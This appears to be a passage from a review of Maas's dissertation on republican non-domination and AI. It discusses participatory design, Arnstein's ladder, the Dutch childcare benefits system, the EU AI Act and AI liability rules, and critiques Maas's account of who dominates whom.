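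The warning about subjectivity soon applied to AI chatbots too. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools Ahead of the 2025 Federal Elections in Germany* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, an AI assistant that offered voters "neutral answers" based on party programmes before the election. Like a questionnaire, a chatbot depends on choices about what to include and how to phrase it, so its neutrality is no easier to guarantee.

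An audit like this can show what voters can find out about an application and where one developer does better than another. The study doesn't discuss domination, but one can infer from Maas's other work that the scores leave out most of what a republican would want to know. One criterion does concern power, namely whether the people consulted have a decisive say. Wahl-O-Mat does well on it because young voters and experts share decisions with the agency on an editorial board. But this is only one of eleven criteria for diversity and fairness, so an application that gave outsiders no say and fully met the other ten would still score 91% in that category. None of the study's 50 criteria concerns whether voters could force the agency to keep its board.

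The scores also leave out how much people depend on the tool. At least 13 voting advice applications were available for Finland's 2023 parliamentary election, and a voter could ignore all of them. By Maas's test, even a badly documented application has little direct power over someone who can easily do without it. Software that decides who receives public benefits could score far higher on the same guidelines yet dominate people far more, because claimants can't take their claim elsewhere.

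## Participation, regulation and public control of innovation

Participatory AI means involving the people affected by a system in its design. For example, people who depend on a benefits office could gain some control over its decisions if they had a say in the software that assesses them. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) support the idea but argue that participatory AI, as researchers usually describe it, does not change who holds power.

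Maas and Moreno Inglés don't object when companies consult people only to make a better or more profitable product, but they care more about participation as a way to give people power. They measure participation with a ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On the lowest rungs, authorities educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, citizens can speak but have little influence. The top rungs are "citizen power", where citizens share decisions with the authorities, take over some of them or control the whole process.

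Suppose the hospital in the earlier example invites heart patients to discuss its threshold of 70. If the managers listen but keep the threshold, the patients are in the middle of the ladder. They would have citizen power if they could lower the threshold to 60 or stop the hospital from using the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés consider the power to refuse a system essential, and cite work by Delgado and colleagues showing that participants often lack it.

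### The cost of participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that participation is expensive and slow, and may lead to worse decisions. He thinks it is justified despite these drawbacks where people are coerced, where their lives are pervasively affected, or where they are part of a system of cooperation. In his view, AI creates none of these conditions, because a court that adopts AI was already coercive and any pervasive effects come from the society around the software. Himmelreich still wants democratic control of AI, but through deliberation about how to govern it rather than more participation.

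Maas and Moreno Inglés dispute his claims about coercion and pervasive effects. They argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it so much that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also deny that AI's effects come from society alone, since developers build values into a system, for example when they choose a definition of fairness. To limit the burden of participation, they would involve representative groups instead of everybody.

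The point about values is convincing, but the point about coercion is weaker. People can't easily opt out of electricity either, yet few would conclude that every power station needs a customer panel. The argument also concerns society as a whole, whereas the costs arise in each project. If nobody can escape AI, parliaments have a good reason to control it, but that doesn't yet show that every hospital should pay for a patient panel, which is closer to what Himmelreich doubts.

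### Goodwill and ownership

Even a well-funded panel can depend on the developers' goodwill, because developers usually decide whom to invite and which suggestions to accept, and they can stop asking at any time. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare the developers to a benevolent dictator, though they admit the comparison may seem extreme. Voluntary ethics guidelines have the same weakness. Maas and Moreno Inglés draw on LaCroix and Mohseni to describe a social dilemma in which each company does best by not taking part, even though all would be better off if they all cooperated.

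Maas and Moreno Inglés also criticise research on participation for paying too little attention to economic structures. They borrow two terms from Marx. The relations of production are how people are organised to make something, which for AI includes miners and data workers who may have little chance of leaving their jobs. The means of production are the assets needed to make it, above all computing power, and a few companies own most of them. They cite a report that deals by Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. A patient panel can hardly influence which systems get built if all the hospitals in the country buy from the same few suppliers.

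They propose making participation legally enforceable. A general law can't list the right stakeholders for every system, because even hospitals in the same country work differently. But it could require an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in each design process. This party would suggest whom to involve and check that developers considered stakeholders' input. Developers would have to publish that input and show what they did with it, and participants could contest the result.

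This would make the heart patients much harder to ignore, but it might not get them to the top of Arnstein's ladder, because a duty to consider their views is weaker than a duty to follow them. By Maas and Moreno Inglés's own standard, the patients would also need the power to refuse the software.

For ownership, they discuss three models:

- Trebor Scholz's platform cooperatives, which workers and other stakeholders own.
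- James Muldoon's "platform socialism", in which the public owns digital assets at a local, regional, national or global level, as close to the local as possible.
- Decentralised autonomous organisations, which use blockchain technology for voting and other parts of cooperative governance.

They present these as starting points and acknowledge that platform socialism has no clear roadmap. Ownership also helps only the people who share in it, so a cooperative of programmers could set the heart patients' threshold with as little regard for the patients as a company would.

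### Gädeke's mugger

Maas needs a clearer account of who dominates whom to choose among remedies. Chapter 6 of the dissertation starts with the familiar interactional account, in which one agent has arbitrary power over another's choices. This account covers only the choices people need to live as equals, such as those about speech, movement and association.

The political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues that domination is structural, meaning that it depends on a social order that gives some people lower standing. On this view, even a mugger with a gun doesn't necessarily dominate the victim. If the power to interfere were enough, it would be unclear whether domination begins with the threat or as soon as the mugger enters the park, and whether it extends to everyone there. A man whom the police will take seriously is the victim of a crime but not of domination, while a woman in a patriarchy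 whose complaint the police will ignore suffers domination as well. Closing the park at night would prevent both muggings, but the police would still see the woman as inferior.

Gädeke calls domination interpersonal when a particular agent interferes with someone of lower standing, and systemic when the person lives under the oppressive order without facing such an agent. Maas finds the argument persuasive but does not entirely reject the interactional account, because Gädeke's version leaves out degrees of domination.

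### The Dutch childcare benefits system

Maas compares three accounts using the example of a system that helped Dutch officials allocate childcare benefits. Because of biased training data, the system was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks, so it mainly harmed immigrants. Maas simplifies the case by imagining that the system awarded benefits automatically.

| Account | Who suffers domination | Who dominates | When | Main remedy |
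|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | People under the system's power, perhaps including future claimants | Its developers and deployers, though the exact agent is unclear | Unclear: during an assessment or earlier | Transparency, participation and regulation |
| Marginalised-group | People from groups that society already oppresses | Those who hold power over these groups | Interpersonally during an assessment, systemically at other times | Ending the underlying injustice |
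| Socio-economic | Everyone in a modern digital society | "Potential successful innovators" | Interpersonally under a new, unregulated system, systemically at other times | Public control of innovation |

The interactional account is hard to apply to a resident who has no children but might have some later. Maas thinks it is too broad to say that the system already dominates this person. But if domination starts only when the system makes a decision, the account no longer reflects the republican idea that power matters even when it is not used.

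The marginalised-group account avoids this problem, since an immigrant family has lower standing before it applies. It also implies that a native Dutch parent suffers no domination, even during an assessment. On this account, the system only worsens an existing injustice, so the domination is not specifically digital. Maas objects that new technology can make people outside marginalised groups vulnerable too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, schools and universities had to change their examinations quickly. Some bought unreliable detection tools that wrongly flagged students' work as plagiarised. Scriptwriters and journalists also faced a change they had not chosen.

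Maas therefore prefers the socio-economic account, which traces digital domination to a presumed freedom to innovate without public control. Maas quotes Torrance and Von Hippel, who observe that the burden of proof generally lies with those who oppose an innovation. Opponents often can't meet it because nobody knows the harms in advance. Early critics of Facebook, for example, could hardly have predicted the part it may later have played in the violence in Myanmar. Some harms show up only in statistics, so a person can't tell whether a system discriminated against them or made a mistake. The technology is already in use by the time lawmakers respond.

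In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It was addressed to "AI labs", which Maas says shows who dominates. The choice of addressee shows who the signatories thought could pause development, but it is weak evidence of how far the labs' power extends, or over whom.

### Whether everyone is dominated

The conclusion that everyone in a digital society lives under domination seems too broad. Maas denies that the childcare system dominates someone merely because that person may one day depend on it. But on the socio-economic account, people suffer systemic domination because the next innovation may affect them, which is the same kind of possibility with a less definite source. Frank Lovett's conditions for domination, which Maas uses elsewhere, require one party to depend on another, and it is hard to say that anyone now depends on the inventor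 of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Maas could reply that the economic order already exists, whoever the next innovator is, just as a patriarchy puts a woman at risk before any particular man threatens her. But patriarchy gives identifiable people a lower standing, whereas the freedom to innovate exposes even innovators to each other's products. The account would be more convincing if it covered only people who rely on a system, or soon will, and can't hold its makers responsible. It could still include a native Dutch parent and a teacher whose school has adopted ChatGPT, without including everyone equally.

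The childcare case is also a poor fit. The Dutch tax authority was a public body carrying out a benefits policy, so its power over parents didn't come from an entrepreneur's freedom to innovate. Maas says it would be wrong to speak of domination in better regulated sectors such as health care, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems in health care dominate patients. The interactional account explains the power of both the benefits office and the hospital more directly, because each controls something that people need.

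Bernd Hoeksema, a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, also starts from republican freedom but makes a narrower claim. In the university's *Online freedom faces renewed pressure*, he argues that users of platforms such as X are under arbitrary power, because Elon Musk could block them or make a topic less visible. He identifies who holds the power and who is subject to it, which avoids much of the vagueness in Maas's account.

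Hoeksema wants investment in public digital infrastructure that a few owners don't control, which resembles the ownership models above. He also asks citizens to choose alternatives to the big platforms. That could work for social media, but it won't help with core AI systems, because a parent can't choose a different benefits office. Public ownership wouldn't be enough for those systems either, since the childcare system was already publicly owned.

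### The EU AI Act

Maas saw the EU's AI Act as the most serious attempt to regulate AI, but finished the dissertation before the Act's main rules applied. One of Maas's criticisms is that the Act makes stakeholder inclusion optional. It remains optional in Recital 96, under which organisations that deploy high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess the impact on fundamental rights.

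The assessment itself is compulsory for public bodies and for private companies that provide public services, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. They have to describe the groups that a system is likely to affect. If the hospital's software counts as high-risk, the hospital would have to record that the software affects heart patients, but it wouldn't have to consult them. CECU warns in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that such assessments could turn into a "tick box culture". Which systems are high-risk is also open to dispute, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), says that this could create loopholes without further guidance.

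Maas also objects to the influence of industry. Maas writes that OpenAI persuaded the European Parliament to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category. Much of what the Act means in practice depends on technical standards written by private bodies, whose experts often work for the companies they help to regulate. These experts have to weigh rights against each other, but they need only a degree or industrial experience, not training in law or the humanities. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used such standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights.

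More seats for civil society might help, but the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that they would be enough. The Commission's Joint Research Centre in effect answers the charge of industry dominance by noting that the Commission asked the standards bodies to help smaller companies and other organisations take part. How well this has worked is disputed, and a complainant to the European Ombudsman alleged that a few large companies still dominate the process.

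The standards have since become more important because the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly so that the standards would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Maas's criticism therefore still concerns the text of the high-risk rules, since nobody has yet seen them in operation.

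The situation has changed much more for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission still prefers to start with technical talks, but companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This weakens Maas's complaint that regulation comes only after innovation, at least for these models in the EU.

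Whether this makes people free in the republican sense depends on how much control they have over the Commission, even indirectly. Individuals can now submit complaints through a dedicated tool, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization. A teacher or student can therefore object, but the Commission and national authorities decide how to respond.

The EU has, by contrast, dropped a planned AI liability directive that Maas mentioned. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a system caused harm, though Maas doubted that it would work for opaque systems. Courts could have presumed causation in some cases and ordered companies to disclose evidence. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission gave up on the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*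 dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

A revised directive on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers software and lets courts lower the standard of proof in difficult cases, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), people can claim for death or injury, including psychological injury, and for damage to property or private data. A heart patient injured by defective software might have a case, but a parent who had only lost childcare benefits would not, because lost income alone isn't on the list.

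### Design for non-domination

Maas calls the overall proposal "design for non-domination". In individual projects, it keeps the participatory methods Maas recommended in 2022. At the institutional level, it requires laws that force developers to take stakeholders' interests into account, and people must be able to contest a system using its deontic provenance. In the hospital, patients' representatives would help decide whether to use the software and where to set the threshold, and the hospital couldn't dismiss them when they became inconvenient.

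The proposal also needs a way to settle disagreements among the people affected. A lower threshold would help some heart patients, but the extra visits would take nurses away from other patients. If heart patients alone controlled the decision, the other patients would be subject to a power they didn't control.

Maas also wants economic reform, because companies will otherwise keep deciding which technologies to build. Some republican theorists think republicanism is incompatible with capitalism, but Maas would first try an "enlightened" capitalism in which businesses put the public interest before profit. Maas is suspicious of venture capital, which lets private investors decide which AI companies grow, but doesn't want to hand those decisions to governments that are already powerful. To avoid both dangers, Maas suggests associative democracy, which leaves much of the decision-making to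 citizens. Maas has not yet worked this out as a plan and treats it as a topic for future research.

This emphasis on the economy came late. When Maas began the doctorate in November 2020, the main worry was that the technical limits of AI systems created a potential for domination. Maas says that view changed because of ChatGPT's release and Elon Musk's role in the war in Ukraine. The release showed how suddenly a company could disrupt institutions that had no say in it. Musk offered Ukraine access to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, then wanted to withdraw because of the cost, until the US government made an agreement with him. He also refused to turn the satellites on for a Ukrainian attack.

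Maas concluded that the deeper problem was an economic order that lets one person become so powerful. The Starlink case supports that worry about private wealth, but explaining it doesn't require the claim that potential innovators dominate everyone. Ukraine depended on a service that one identifiable man could switch off, and that is domination even on the interactional account that Maas came to consider insufficient.
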